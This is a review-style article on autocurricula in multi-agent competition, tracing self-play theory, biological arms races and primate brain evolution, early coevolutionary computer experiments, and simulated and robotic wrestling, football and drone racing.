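# Emergent autocurricula and tool use from multi-agent competition

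## How competition can teach: the basic ideas

An autocurriculum is a sequence of challenges that adapting agents create for one another, without a designer setting the sequence. When two agents compete and one finds a better way to play, the other has a new problem to solve, and its solution becomes the next problem for the first. Leibo, Hughes and colleagues at the AI laboratory DeepMind named the idea in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (2019). Later that year, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues described a well-known case in *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*. They had teams of simulated agents play hide-and-seek, with rewards that depended almost entirely on who could see whom. The hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes, and the seekers learned to use ramps to climb in.

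The subject belongs mostly to machine learning and game theory, with a good deal borrowed from evolutionary biology. It needs a small vocabulary.

### Learning from reward

In this field, an agent is a program that acts in an environment, such as a board game or a simulated room. At each step it receives an observation, takes an action and gets a number called the reward, which can be positive, negative or zero. In many games the reward is zero most of the time. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In most modern work the policy is a neural network, a very large formula with adjustable numerical settings. Reinforcement learning changes those settings by trial and error to increase the total reward. Roughly, it makes actions more likely if they led to more reward and less likely if they led to less. In chess, the kind of example Plaat (2020) uses in the textbook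 *Learning to Play*, the observation is the position on the board, an action is a move, and the reward arrives at the end as a win, a loss or a draw.

The method is attractive largely because nobody has to tell the agent which moves were good. This also makes learning difficult, because an agent can only reinforce behaviour it has already tried, and it almost never produces a long, intricate piece of behaviour by accident. One remedy is a curriculum, a sequence of tasks that directs learning, often from easy to hard. Schools use curricula, but according to Plaat, machine learning mostly has not, because somebody must first rank the tasks by difficulty and for most problems no such ranking exists.

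A second drawback of a single fixed task is that once an agent has solved it, "there is little room to improve", as Baker and colleagues observe. Leibo and colleagues give the example of a solitary Go player who tries to surround as much territory as possible with black stones on a board of 19 by 19 points. The solution is to place stones all along the edge, which takes 72 stones and encloses the other 289 points. After that, the player has nothing more to learn. Adding a second player, who places a white stone after each black one, turns the task into the game of Go, which has occupied people for millennia. The board is the same, so all the added difficulty comes from the opponent, whose stones get in the way and whose plans must be answered.

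### An opponent of equal skill

Suitable opponents usually come from self-play, which means training an agent against copies or earlier versions of itself. Its opponents then improve as it does. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, called this a natural curriculum because an environment full of agents at the learner's own level is about as difficult as it should be, whatever that level is.

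There is some arithmetic behind the claim. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, work with Elo ratings, the scheme familiar from chess, in which the chance that player v beats player w depends only on the difference between their ratings f(v) and f(w):

P(v beats w) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(f(v) − f(w))))

Here α is a positive constant that fixes the scale. With α = 1, a learner that improves by one unit against an opponent who was its equal raises its win rate from 50 to 73 per cent. The same improvement raises the win rate from 99.3 to 99.8 per cent against an opponent five units weaker, and from 0.7 to 1.8 per cent against one five units stronger. Reinforcement learning relies on differences in reward, and these are very small at both extremes.

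DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero is the standard success story. It started with no human games to imitate and played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. By then it was stronger than the original AlphaGo, which had trained for weeks or months, starting from a database of expert games. Plaat attributes the speed to the curriculum. That is plausible, but the newer program also had a simpler design, with one neural network instead of three, so the comparison doesn't isolate the curriculum's effect.

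Equal skill is not always enough, either. Two simulated wrestlers that cannot yet stand will rarely win a bout except by luck, so Bansal and colleagues had to reward theirs for basic movement at the start of training.

Self-play is interesting beyond winning games because agents may pick up skills that nobody specified. Researchers call such skills "emergent", often loosely. Here, a behaviour is emergent if no reward term targeted it and no demonstration showed it, whether or not it was surprising. In a penalty shoot-out game from Bansal and colleagues, a goalkeeper that made a save earned a bonus if it had touched the ball, so touching the ball does not count as emergent there. In hide-and-seek, no agent was rewarded for touching a box, so building a shelter does count.

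### Games with a best player, and games without one

Much of the theory concerns two-player zero-sum games, in which one side's gain equals the other side's loss. In any game, a best response is the policy that scores highest against a given opponent or mixture of opponents. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, gives the example of a rock-paper-scissors opponent who plays rock 60 per cent of the time. Suppose that this opponent plays paper and scissors 20 per cent of the time each, and that a win counts +1 and a loss −1. Paper then wins six rounds in ten and loses two, an average of +0.4 per round, while rock averages 0 and scissors −0.4. The best response is therefore to play paper in every round.

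A player who always plays paper loses to scissors. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing alone. In rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each move at random one third of the time. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) explains that any fixed move loses every round to an opponent who knows about it, while the even mix breaks even, on average, against everyone. This means an equilibrium player gains no advantage even against an opponent who always plays rock.

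Transitive strength is skill in the ordinary sense, where stronger players beat weaker ones. If A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C, so a single rating per player is enough to predict who wins. A strategic cycle is a set of strategies in which each beats the next and the last beats the first. Rock-paper-scissors is purely cyclic. Few games are purely one or the other, as Balduzzi and colleagues note, but cycles are common in games where players move at the same time or cannot see everything, such as poker and the war game StarCraft.

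In self-play, training against the latest version of oneself is sound only if a version that beats its predecessor also beats all the earlier ones. This holds when strength is transitive, but when strategies beat one another in a cycle, the learner can improve against one opponent while getting worse against another.

### Two learners at rock-paper-scissors

Suppose a learner in rock-paper-scissors starts by always playing rock, and each new version plays the best response to the previous one. Version 2 plays paper, version 3 plays scissors and version 4 plays rock again. Each new version always beats its predecessor, so a chart of results against the latest opponent would show only wins. But version 4 is the same as version 1, and version 3 always loses to version 1. The learner can go through 3,000 versions this way without getting any better overall.

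In fictitious play, which George Brown introduced in 1951, each new version of a player is the best response to the average of all the past versions. Julia Robinson proved in the same year that in two-player zero-sum games the players' average strategies converge to equilibrium.

The second learner also starts with rock, and when two moves are equally good it keeps playing its current one. Paper is the best response to a history of one rock, so it switches to paper and plays it for three rounds. The history then holds one rock and three papers. Scissors would have scored +2 against that history (three wins, one loss) and paper +1, so the learner switches to scissors for six rounds. It then plays nine rocks, twelve papers, fifteen scissors and so on, with each run three rounds longer than the last. The table gives the learner's average play at the end of several of these runs, when the mix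 is most lopsided.

| Rounds so far | Rock | Paper | Scissors | What a perfect opponent could win per round against this mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |
| 4 | 25% | 75% | 0% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 10% | 30% | 60% | 0.30 |
| 19 | 52.6% | 15.8% | 31.6% | 0.21 |
| 109 | 25.7% | 33.0% | 41.3% | 0.08 |
| 9,964 | 34.2% | 32.5% | 33.3% | 0.008 |

The average of the learner's past versions approaches one third for each move. The latest version always plays a single move, in longer and longer runs, so anyone who knows which move it is playing can beat it. To get the benefit of the average, a player has to draw one of the past versions at random for each round. When the policy is a neural network, programmers do something similar by keeping old copies and drawing training opponents from among them. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues,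 2024) calls this fictitious self-play. *Disc Game Dynamics* (2025) covers a version of the method that gives recent versions more weight than older ones.

Averaging the moves of a learner that goes in circles doesn't always give the equilibrium strategy. It does in rock-paper-scissors, where the first learner's endless cycle averages out at one third for each move. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* gives a counterexample with two moves, A and B. The first player gets 1 if both choose A, gets 4 if both choose B, and loses 2 if they differ. The second player's score is the negative of the first's. At equilibrium both choose A two thirds of the time. Players who keep responding to each other's latest move end up choosing A only half the time, and an opponent who always played A against such a first player would gain half a point per round on average.

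Fictitious play fixes this, but slowly. In the table, going from about a hundred rounds to about ten thousand cuts the perfect opponent's winnings by a factor of ten. Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, proved that a learner of this kind does at least about that well in rock-paper-scissors and a family of larger games like it, however it breaks ties. But Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, constructed a game with twenty moves per player in which a tenfold reduction takes ten thousand times as many rounds, and showed how to build even slower ones. The choice of training opponents can therefore stop a learner from going in circles and still leave it improving slowly. The mathematics of cycles gives further guidance on which opponents to choose.

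Neither of the two learners invents anything. The first finds the three available moves and then repeats them, and the second settles towards the one mixture that nobody can exploit. Leibo and colleagues warn that competition does not generally guarantee new challenges. It may repeat the same ones, and in games with few strategies they expect it to approach an equilibrium, where learning stops. Go and chess seemed different to them. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered a number of standard human corner sequences and later dropped some of them for its own variations, apparently to its benefit.

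Cycling through the same strategies can look just like progress from within the competition, because in both cases the newest version keeps beating the previous one. Does competition keep producing new skills, or does it eventually repeat itself or stop, and what determines which happens?

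## Arms races in nature and in early computer experiments, 1973 to 2004

Biologists were debating whether competition produces new abilities long before anyone trained neural networks against each other. Species that hunt, infect or compete with one another are part of each other's surroundings, so an improvement in one can be a setback for the others. Sometimes this produces new abilities, and sometimes the same few strategies keep replacing one another. Programmers who tried the idea on computers, mostly from about 1990, saw both outcomes and found other ways competition can fail.

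### Running to stay in place

The American biologist Leigh Van Valen began with a pattern in the fossil record. In "A New Evolutionary Law" (1973), Van Valen looked at how long the members of many animal groups had lasted before dying out. According to Solé (2022), in *Revisiting Leigh Van Valen's "A New Evolutionary Law" (1973)*, the number of survivors in most groups followed an exponential curve:

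N(t) = N₀e^(−λt)

Here N₀ is the number of species at the start, N(t) is the number left after t million years, and λ is a constant risk of extinction. If λ is 0.1 per million years, half the species disappear in about 7 million years, and half of the remainder in the next 7 million. A species that has lasted 20 million years is no safer than a new one, which is odd if natural selection makes species steadily better at surviving.

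Van Valen proposed that as a species improves, its enemies and competitors improve too. He called this the Red Queen hypothesis, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who tells Alice that it takes all the running you can do to keep in the same place. He also thought the process could be described by "an unstudied aspect of zero-sum game theory". Several leading journals rejected his paper, so he founded a journal and published it there. The name is now used well beyond biology, including for an experiment in which language models write rival programs for the game Core War.

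The law of constant extinction has held up less well than the Red Queen metaphor. Other researchers soon questioned it, though Solé notes that it fits some groups with good fossil records. The rival Court Jester model emphasizes climate and geology. The two accounts may be compatible if conflict between species matters most over short periods and the physical environment matters most over long ones. Vermeij and Roopnarine (2013), in *Reining in the Red Queen*, found Red Queen dynamics in only a small minority of the outcomes they modelled. Most biologists now use a narrower version, described by Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues (2014) in *Running with the Red Queen*, in which species must keep evolving to survive their evolving enemies, yet their average fitness stays the same. Average fitness can stay constant when every side is improving, and also when they repeatedly return to earlier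 traits.

### Escalation and cycles

Dawkins and Krebs (1979), in *Arms races between and within species*, described how an adaptation in predators changes which prey survive, leading the prey to evolve a counter-adaptation. If this continues in both directions, the result may be a runaway escalation. To address which side should be ahead, they proposed the life-dinner principle, which holds that natural selection acts more strongly on a rabbit, which is running for its life, than on a fox, which is only running for its dinner.

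It is an appealing argument, but it concerns a single chase. McLean, Herberstein and Kokko (2024), in *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*, built a mathematical model to see what follows over many. They measured selection by how much an individual would lengthen its life, in proportion, by slightly improving its odds in an attack. Selection is stronger on the prey only if

b < (ap)² × (predators / prey) × (μ_predator / μ_prey)

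where a is how often each predator attacks, p is the share of attacks that succeed, each μ is a death rate from unrelated causes, and b measures how quickly failed hunts lead to starvation. Suppose that a = 1, p = 0.5, b = 0.1 and both μ are 1. With equal numbers of predators and prey, selection is twice as strong on the prey. With ten prey for each predator, it is three and a half times as strong on the predators, because any one rabbit seldom meets a fox. Prey usually do outnumber their predators, so the life-dinner principle is easily overridden.

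In one well-known natural arms race, the prey can kill the predator. Rough-skinned newts in western North America carry tetrodotoxin, the pufferfish poison, and some garter snakes eat them anyway. Frozen Evolution's *Coevolution often resembles an arms race* uses the snakes' resistance as its example of an arms race. Where the newts are more poisonous, the snakes are generally more resistant. But when Hanifin, Brodie and Brodie (2008) compared the two species place by place, they found that in up to a third of locations the snakes were far more resistant than the local newts were poisonous. They never found the reverse. Where the snakes are this resistant, a slightly more poisonous newt is no safer than its neighbours, so the arms race cannot continue.

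Side-blotched lizards are the standard example of a cycle. Sinervo and Lively (1996) studied them in California, where males have one of three throat colours. Orange males are aggressive and take over large territories from blue males. Yellow males hold no territory, but they look like females and sneak matings on the large territories, which the orange males cannot watch closely. Blue males keep small territories and guard their mates, which helps them keep yellow males away. When one type becomes common, the type that beats it gains a reproductive advantage. Between 1990 and 1995 this advantage passed from blue to orange to yellow and back to blue, as in rock-paper-scissors, and the population kept adapting without a fourth strategy appearing.

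### The social intelligence hypothesis

In *The social function of intellect* (1976), the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey applied similar reasoning to rivals within one species. He began with the puzzle that apes in laboratories solved problems that seemed much harder than any they faced in the wild. He had spent two months watching gorillas in the Virunga mountains, where food was plentiful, predators were few, and the animals did little but eat, sleep and play. Chimpanzees did use tools, for instance to fish for termites, but they seemed to learn such techniques by trial and error or imitation, with little need for creative reasoning.

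Humphrey argued that primates needed their intelligence to deal with one another. On this view, Robinson Crusoe's island became truly difficult when Man Friday arrived. Unlike a termite mound, other chimpanzees change their behaviour in response to a chimpanzee's plans, so social life requires looking ahead, as chess does. Because the rivals belong to the same breeding population, any inherited trait that helps an animal outwit the others will spread, and its descendants will face cleverer rivals. Humphrey called this a ratchet. It resembles self-play more than the race between foxes and rabbits does, because each improvement soon spreads to the opponents. He expected it to stop eventually, probably when settling arguments took more time than the animals could spare from finding food.

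A later version of the argument, the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis, which Byrne and Whiten popularised in 1988, emphasised deception and manipulation. Another, the anthropologist Robin Dunbar's social brain hypothesis, was easier to test because it predicted that primates in larger groups would have a larger neocortex, the brain's outer layer, relative to the rest of the brain. Dunbar's data from the 1990s showed this relationship, but no comparable one between relative neocortex size and the amount of fruit in the diet. Leibo and colleagues later drew on this tradition in their work on autocurricula.

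DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017) studied a much larger sample of primates than Dunbar's in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*. They found that diet predicted brain size and several measures of social life did not. Fruit eaters had larger brains than leaf eaters, after allowing for body size and shared ancestry. In *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*, the anthropologist Alex DeCasien recalls seeing Dunbar's graphs as an undergraduate and being convinced by them.

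Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022), in *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*, used a method that allows for the time brains take to adapt to new conditions. Across 128 primate species, diet, mating system and group size together explained 31 per cent of the variation in brain size that body size did not explain. More complex mating systems generally went with larger brains, but group size itself had a slightly negative effect. The group-size result counts somewhat against the simplest form of the social brain hypothesis, but less against Humphrey's, which concerned the need to outmanoeuvre others rather than their number.

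The dispute continues. Dunbar (2026), in *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited*, argues that two studies that found no link between brain size and group size tested what limits brain size, although they meant to test what selects for it. On this account, primates evolved larger brains to manage the large groups that protected them from predators, and eating more fruit supplied the energy. That may be right, but the analysis rests on only 31 pairs of species. The explanations are also hard to separate because social and ecological complexity tend to vary together in primates (Shultz and Dunbar, 2022).

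Evidence from other animals is mixed. Speechley, Ashton and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analyses reveal support for the Social Intelligence Hypothesis*, found a positive relationship overall between sociality and cognition, mostly in mammals and birds. But social rivalry isn't necessary for a large brain, since octopuses, squid and cuttlefish have large brains and live mostly alone. Basava, Bendixen and colleagues (2026), in *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods*, compared 79 species and found larger brains in those living in shallow water or on the seafloor, with no link to sociality.

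Even where sociality matters, the abilities it produces may be limited to social tasks. *Group Size Predicts Social but Not Nonsocial Cognition in Lemurs* (MacLean, Sandel and colleagues, 2013) tested 96 lemurs from six species. Those from species that live in larger groups were better at taking food that a human competitor was not watching, but no better at a nonsocial task.

None of these comparisons tests the ratchet directly, because a correlation between group life and brains doesn't show that cleverer rivals drove the change. Humphrey saw this difficulty in 1976 and wanted a laboratory test in which the problem kept changing, partly because of what the subject did. He suggested that the other player could be a computer-controlled machine.

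### Parasites and block creatures

Most of the early computer experiments used evolutionary algorithms, which score each candidate design in a population, copy the better ones with random changes, and repeat this over many generations. The scoring test is normally fixed, but Danny Hillis, a computer designer, made the test evolve as well.

The task in Hillis's 1990 experiment was to build a sorting network, a fixed list of comparisons that puts any input in order. At each comparison, the network swaps two items if they are in the wrong order. Three comparisons are enough for three items: first and second, second and third, then first and second again. The best sixteen-item network that people had designed dated from 1969 and used 60 comparisons. Fully checking a sixteen-item network means trying all 65,536 possible sequences of sixteen zeros and ones, because a network that sorts all of those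 will sort any sixteen items.

Hillis's best evolved sorting network needed 65 comparisons when he used ordinary tests. Hillis then added a second population, the "parasites", each a small set of test sequences. Networks scored points for sorting the sequences, and parasites scored points when the networks failed. With parasites, the best network needed only 61 comparisons. If many networks settled on a design with the same flaw, the parasites that exposed it multiplied and the design stopped scoring well. The computer also spent less time on tests that every network could pass.

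Hillis's result is unusually clear evidence that competition can help, because a correct network with fewer comparisons is better regardless of its opponents. However, his best network still used one more comparison than the human record, and he had given the networks the same first 32 comparisons as the record holder.

Karl Sims (1994) let the bodies evolve too. Sims's creatures were assemblies of rigid blocks with joints, in a simulated world with gravity and friction, and a small network of sensors and artificial neurons drove each one. Two creatures started on opposite sides of a cube, and when time ran out each received a score based on its own distance from the cube and its opponent's:

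score = 1 + (opponent's distance − own distance) / (sum of both distances)

A creature one unit from the cube scored 1.5 if its opponent was three units away, and the opponent scored 0.5. The two scores always added up to 2, so the contest was effectively zero-sum. Some creatures lunged at the cube, some wrapped limbs around it, and others shoved their opponent away.

Shoving was not fully emergent as defined earlier, because the score directly rewarded a greater distance between the opponent and the cube. The limbs and the ways of using them are better examples of emergence, since they were not part of the score. A score in this contest depends on the opponent, so, unlike the length of a sorting network, it cannot be used to tell whether both sides are improving.

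### How simulated arms races fail

*Tracking the Red Queen* (Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller, 1995) dealt with the problem of measuring progress when simulated pursuers and evaders evolve together. If the pursuers win half their contests in both generation 100 and generation 500, both sides may have improved, stayed the same, or even got worse at the same rate. Cliff and Miller saved the best individual from each generation, then matched later pursuers against earlier evaders and later evaders against earlier pursuers. If progress is real, later pursuers should beat the old evaders more and more easily. If the two sides are cycling, the pursuers will keep losing to evaders that their ancestors could catch.

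Biologists have run the same test with living animals. Decaestecker and colleagues (2007) revived dormant eggs of the water flea *Daphnia*, and spores of a bacterium that infects it, from layers of mud in a pond. They then exposed water fleas from one layer to bacteria from others. The bacteria were best at infecting water fleas from their own time and worse at infecting those from earlier and later layers. They had adapted to their current hosts but lost some of their ability to infect earlier ones. Solé calls this an especially good example of the Red Queen, and it fits a pattern in which rare types have an advantage until they become common.

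Richard Watson and Jordan Pollack (2001) stripped competition down to almost nothing. In their simplest game each player is a string of 100 zeros and ones, and the player with more ones wins. Strength is perfectly transitive and the best player is obvious. Yet two competing populations can still fail to reach it. The breakdown happens in a few steps:

1. By luck, every player in population A comes to have between 60 and 70 ones, while every player in population B has between 40 and 50.
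2. Every A player now beats every B player. An A player with 70 ones scores no better than one with 60, and a B player with 50 scores no better than one with 40.
3. Selection has nothing to choose between, so random changes take over. In a string with mostly ones, a random change is more likely to remove a one than to add one, and population A gets worse.
4. The scores stay the same throughout the decline, until the populations overlap again.

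Disengagement occurs when one side wins so completely that neither side learns. It is the extreme case of a mismatch in ratings. The garter snakes that evolved more resistance than their newts' toxin could overcome are a counterpart in nature.

Watson and Pollack produced cycles in a game where each player had two numbers. Players were compared only on the number where they were closer, and the higher value won. Take A = (2, 9), B = (6, 8) and C = (3, 6). A beats B on the second number, B beats C on the second, and C beats A on the first. A player with the maximum on both numbers still loses to nobody, so a game with cycles can have a best player, but beating the current opponent may not lead there. In another version, players were compared on the number where they differed more, and populations tended to improve on one number while the other declined.

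Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew (1997) had already proposed several remedies and tried them on Nim and three-dimensional noughts and crosses. The best known is the hall of fame, which saves the best player from each generation and tests new players against a random sample of these past champions as well as their current opponents. This rewards players for keeping old skills, much as fictitious play does. The old champions can also help a side losing every current contest, since it may be able to beat some of them. They do little for the winning side, which probably beats them already.

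Another of their methods, competitive fitness sharing, protects unusual skills. Each opponent is worth one point, divided equally among the players that beat it. If nine players beat one opponent, each gets a ninth of a point, while the only player to beat a different opponent gets a whole point. That player survives even if it is otherwise mediocre, so the population keeps its rare skill.

John Cartlidge and Seth Bullock (2004) tackled disengagement directly by penalizing parasites that won too often. They scored a parasite by 2x/v − x²/v², where x is its share of victories relative to that of the most successful parasite in its population, and v is the value of x that scores highest. With v = 0.75, a parasite with x = 1 scores the same as one with x = 0.5. Parasites that leave their opponents some chance therefore have more offspring, and the opponents continue to get useful feedback. However,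 the programmer has to choose v, and the contest is no longer zero-sum because parasites are not rewarded simply for winning.

### Where the analogy with evolution holds, and where it breaks

The basic feedback is the same in nature and in these programs. Escalation, cycling and disengagement occur in both, and researchers can test both water fleas and simulated pursuers by matching one generation against another. But in the programs, a programmer usually decides which opponents meet and how often. This removes the imbalance between rare foxes and common rabbits that McLean and colleagues found so important. It also preserves a population that keeps losing, which in nature might die out.

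The larger difference is that evolution has no fixed game, whereas Sims's creatures always competed over distance from a cube, however they changed. A snake that cannot cope with a poisonous newt can switch to other prey, which brings it new rivals. Animals also change the environment they compete in. A beaver's dam turns a stream into a pond, which changes the conditions for the beaver's offspring and for many other species. In Humphrey's account, society becomes more complex as its members become cleverer, which gives them harder problems to solve.

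Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024), in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, argue that arms races alone produce limited innovation for much this reason. They write that as skill rises in two-player zero-sum games, the strategies still worth playing shrink to a small set that beat one another in cycles. They suspect that continuing innovation needs other kinds of interaction. The limit can be a long way off, as Go shows. The lizards live in as rich a world as any animal, yet their three strategies still cycled, so a richer world may give competitors more to discover but doesn't guarantee that they will discover it.

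## Wrestling and football: motor skills from competition between simulated bodies

Sims had let his creatures' bodies evolve along with their behaviour. In 2017 Bansal and colleagues, most of them at the AI company OpenAI, kept the bodies fixed and used reinforcement learning to train the policies that moved them. The arenas were almost bare, so most of the difficulty lay in controlling a body with many joints while an opponent got in the way.

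### Two bodies and four games

One body, the "ant", has four legs and eight motorised joints, and the other, the "humanoid", has arms, legs and 17 motorised joints. At each step a policy receives information such as joint angles and the opponent's position, and sends a command to every joint. A physics simulator then calculates the resulting motion. In all four games the winner normally gets +1,000 and the loser −1,000.

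| Game | Aim | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal | Reach the far side before an opponent running the other way | Both get −1,000 if neither arrives |
| You Shall Not Pass | One agent runs for the far side and the other blocks it | A blocker that succeeds but has fallen over gets 0 |
| Sumo | Knock the opponent down or push it out of the ring | Both get −1,000 for a draw |
| Kick and Defend | Kick a ball through a goal, or stop it | A successful goalkeeper gets 500 extra for touching the ball and 500 for still standing |

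The exceptions mean the games are not strictly zero-sum. In sumo, for instance, both wrestlers receive the same penalty for a draw as for a defeat, so neither gains by stalling.

### Getting the contest started

To get untrained agents past the stage where they win only by luck, Bansal and colleagues paid them a starting reward for basic movement at every step, then gradually phased it out:

r_t = α_t s_t + (1 − α_t) · [t = T] · R

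Here s_t is the starting reward at step t, R is the reward for the match result, and T is the last step. The bracket equals 1 at the last step and 0 otherwise. The weight α falls linearly from 1 to 0 over roughly the first 10 to 15 per cent of training, and after that only the match result counts toward the reward.

The starting reward gave a humanoid sumo wrestler 5 points for each step on which its body was high enough off the ground, and took away 5 otherwise. It also deducted points for distance from the centre of the ring, effort and impacts. Ignoring those deductions, 200 steps of standing earned 1,000 points at full weight. When the weight, α, had fallen to 0.5, the same 200 steps earned 500 points, as did a win. At α = 0.1, they earned 100 points and a win earned 900. In three of the four games, the starting reward was phased out over 500 rounds of training with 409,600 steps in each,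 or about 205 million steps in total.

The other difficulty was choosing opponents. When ants in Run to Goal always trained against the latest version of their rival, one side pulled ahead early and the other never recovered, much like the disengagement Watson and Pollack had found with binary strings. Training the ants against randomly chosen older versions was more stable.

How far back to go when choosing past opponents for training depended on the agent's body. For sumo, Bansal and colleagues trained agents on four ranges of past opponents, then matched them against one another. The table gives each agent's average win rate against the other three. The rates are low overall because of draws.

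| Training opponents | Humanoid | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 25% | 34% |
| Most recent fifth of the history | 40% | 36% |
| More recent half | 63% | 36% |
| Whole history | 35% | 50% |

This is probably because the earliest humanoids cannot stand, so an agent learns very little from beating them, while even an ant that moves at random is hard to push out of a small ring. Training against random past opponents can also be slow. Zhong, Zhou and Peng (2020), in *Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization*, trained several agents at once and matched each one with the opponent that was currently hardest for it. In tests that included simulated sumo, their agents learned faster than agents that faced random past versions.

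After very long training, agents also specialized in beating their own opponent and did poorly against unfamiliar ones. Bansal and colleagues therefore trained three policies together, drawing opponents from the past and present versions of all three. The best humanoid from this group clearly beat the best of three trained separately. The ants gained little, perhaps because separately trained ants already behaved much alike. Even so, other researchers later defeated these wrestlers with opponents that behaved oddly and hardly wrestled.

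### How much did competition teach?

In You Shall Not Pass, the blocking humanoid learned to raise its hands and the runner eventually learned to duck. Sumo humanoids took a stable stance and used their heads to knock each other over. In one run a wrestler charged, and its opponent stepped out of the way at the edge of the ring. Kickers moved quickly left and right near the ball, apparently to fool the goalkeeper. This purpose is an interpretation, since Bansal and colleagues did not measure whether goalkeepers stopped fewer of the shots that followed.

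They concluded that competition can produce behaviour "far more complex than the environment itself". The claim is hard to test because they gave no measure of complexity. The rules and arenas are simple, but a body with 17 motorised joints is not, and learning to control it is a large part of the task. They also initially rewarded runners for moving forward and kickers for getting close to the ball and moving it towards the goal, so kicking is only partly emergent in the sense used here, although ducking and sidestepping are emergent.

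Besides the competition, the researchers had to provide another curriculum by gradually increasing the variation in the ball's position. Kickers that always trained with the ball in one place learned to score only from there, and kickers that faced widely varied positions from the start never learned to kick.

The researchers checked whether the starting reward explained everything by training some agents that kept receiving it throughout. These agents lost to those whose starting reward had been phased out. The sumo wrestlers among them just stood and moved towards the centre, and the kickers carried the ball along instead of kicking it, which made them easy to stop. So the other agents learned something from the match result that they had not learned from the starting reward. The test does not show whether the opponent had to keep improving. That would require a comparison with agents that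 had the same start and then learned to beat a fixed opponent.

The wind test has a similar gap. Bansal and colleagues took a sumo humanoid, removed its opponent and hit it with simulated gusts every 50 steps, for up to 500 steps. With the weakest gusts it lasted 372 steps on average, against 179 for a humanoid that had trained alone to walk. With the strongest, the figures were 123 and 95. The wrestler had learned something useful outside sumo. But early in training it had been rewarded for standing near the middle of a ring, whereas the other humanoid was walking when the gusts came, so some of the wrestler's advantage may not come from competition.

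### From chasing the ball to passing it

DeepMind's simulated footballers had even more preparation before competing. In *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football*, Liu, Lever and colleagues (2021) gave each player a body with 56 controllable joint movements. The players first learned human-like movement from an hour and three-quarters of motion recordings, then practised following a target, dribbling, shooting and kicking to a chosen spot. A population of 16 players then began two-against-two matches. They received rewards for scoring goals, for moving quickly towards the ball and for sending it quickly towards the opposing goal.

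For about the first day of training, both members of a team tended to crowd around the ball, but over the following weeks they spread out. By the end of the six-week run, exactly one player on a team was within two metres of the ball more than 85 per cent of the time. About 6 per cent of touches were passes, and about 40 per cent of those passes travelled more than ten metres.

Players were not directly rewarded for passing or keeping apart, and the reward for approaching the ball, if anything, encouraged crowding. This makes the teamwork a better example of emergence than the running or dribbling, though it was still fairly basic. In a situation designed to favour a pass, players kicked towards their teammate's side about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Teammates also shared the reward for a goal, so competition was not their only incentive to cooperate.

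Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained real robots 51 centimetres tall to play one-against-one football. They trained the policies entirely in simulation, where they varied the floor friction, delayed the robots' observations and pushed the robots at random. Real robots fell every step or two when their policies had trained without these disturbances. A real robot whose policy had trained with them got up and scored within ten seconds in 58 per cent of attempts, compared with 70 per cent in simulation.

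These robots also needed some training before self-play. When they were rewarded only for goals, they learned to roll to the ball and knock it in with a leg. When the researchers added rewards for movement and a penalty for lying down, the robots got up and stood still. The researchers solved this by first teaching getting up and scoring separately, using an opponent that collapsed almost at once for the scoring training.

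The finished robots walked at 0.57 metres per second, nearly three times as fast as the 0.20 a scripted controller managed on the same machine. This is impressive but weak evidence about competition, because the researchers had rewarded forward speed. The robots' defending is better evidence. In all ten simulated trials where the opponent had the ball, the learned player moved between the ball and its own goal before approaching. When the opponent was away from the ball, the player went straight for the ball.

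Haarnoja and colleagues also made a comparison close to the one missing from the wrestling experiments. They trained some players by self-play and others against the six fixed opponents used for testing. The self-play group did slightly better against those opponents.

Their best choice of past opponents was nearly the reverse of the one for humanoid sumo. Drawing from the earliest quarter of saved versions worked better than drawing from all of them, apparently because the opponents then improved slowly enough for training to remain stable. No single opponent age seems to work best in general.

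These robots relied on external cameras to locate the ball and each other. The 2024 follow-up, *Learning Robot Soccer from Egocentric Vision*, instead used what a robot sees from its own position. Humanoids now also play in larger teams. In *B-Human '26*, Hasselbring, Laue and colleagues (2026) describe eleven-against-eleven demonstration matches, for which they adapted ideas from older leagues of the robot football competition RoboCup.

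### Races, rallies and boxing matches

The clearest evidence that competing against a rival can teach motor skill comes from small racing drones. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) gave a drone 10 points for passing through a gate while in the lead, 5 for passing through one while behind, and 50 for completing a lap first. They made small deductions for crashes and violent turns but did not directly reward speed. They trained other drones with the same reward but no rival, and others with the usual reward for progress towards the next gate.

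The drones trained with a rival won 91 per cent of their simulated races on average. On the harder of two tracks, with obstacles added, the drone trained alone on the same reward failed all 50 of its three-lap runs. Training on the progress reward did no better, since that reward penalised any detour away from the next gate. On the easier track without obstacles, the drones trained with a rival had a much smaller advantage over solo training, winning 62 per cent of races.

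Racing against a rival penalises slow flying, which probably explains part of the result. In simulation, the competitive policy reached 9.9 metres per second against an active opponent and 8.7 once the opponent had crashed. It also learned to block. The drones were not learning from victory alone, since the 5 points for passing any gate still guided them along a route. They coped badly with unfamiliar behaviour. In three real races against a weak, erratic opponent, the competitive drone crashed every time, twice when it was well ahead.

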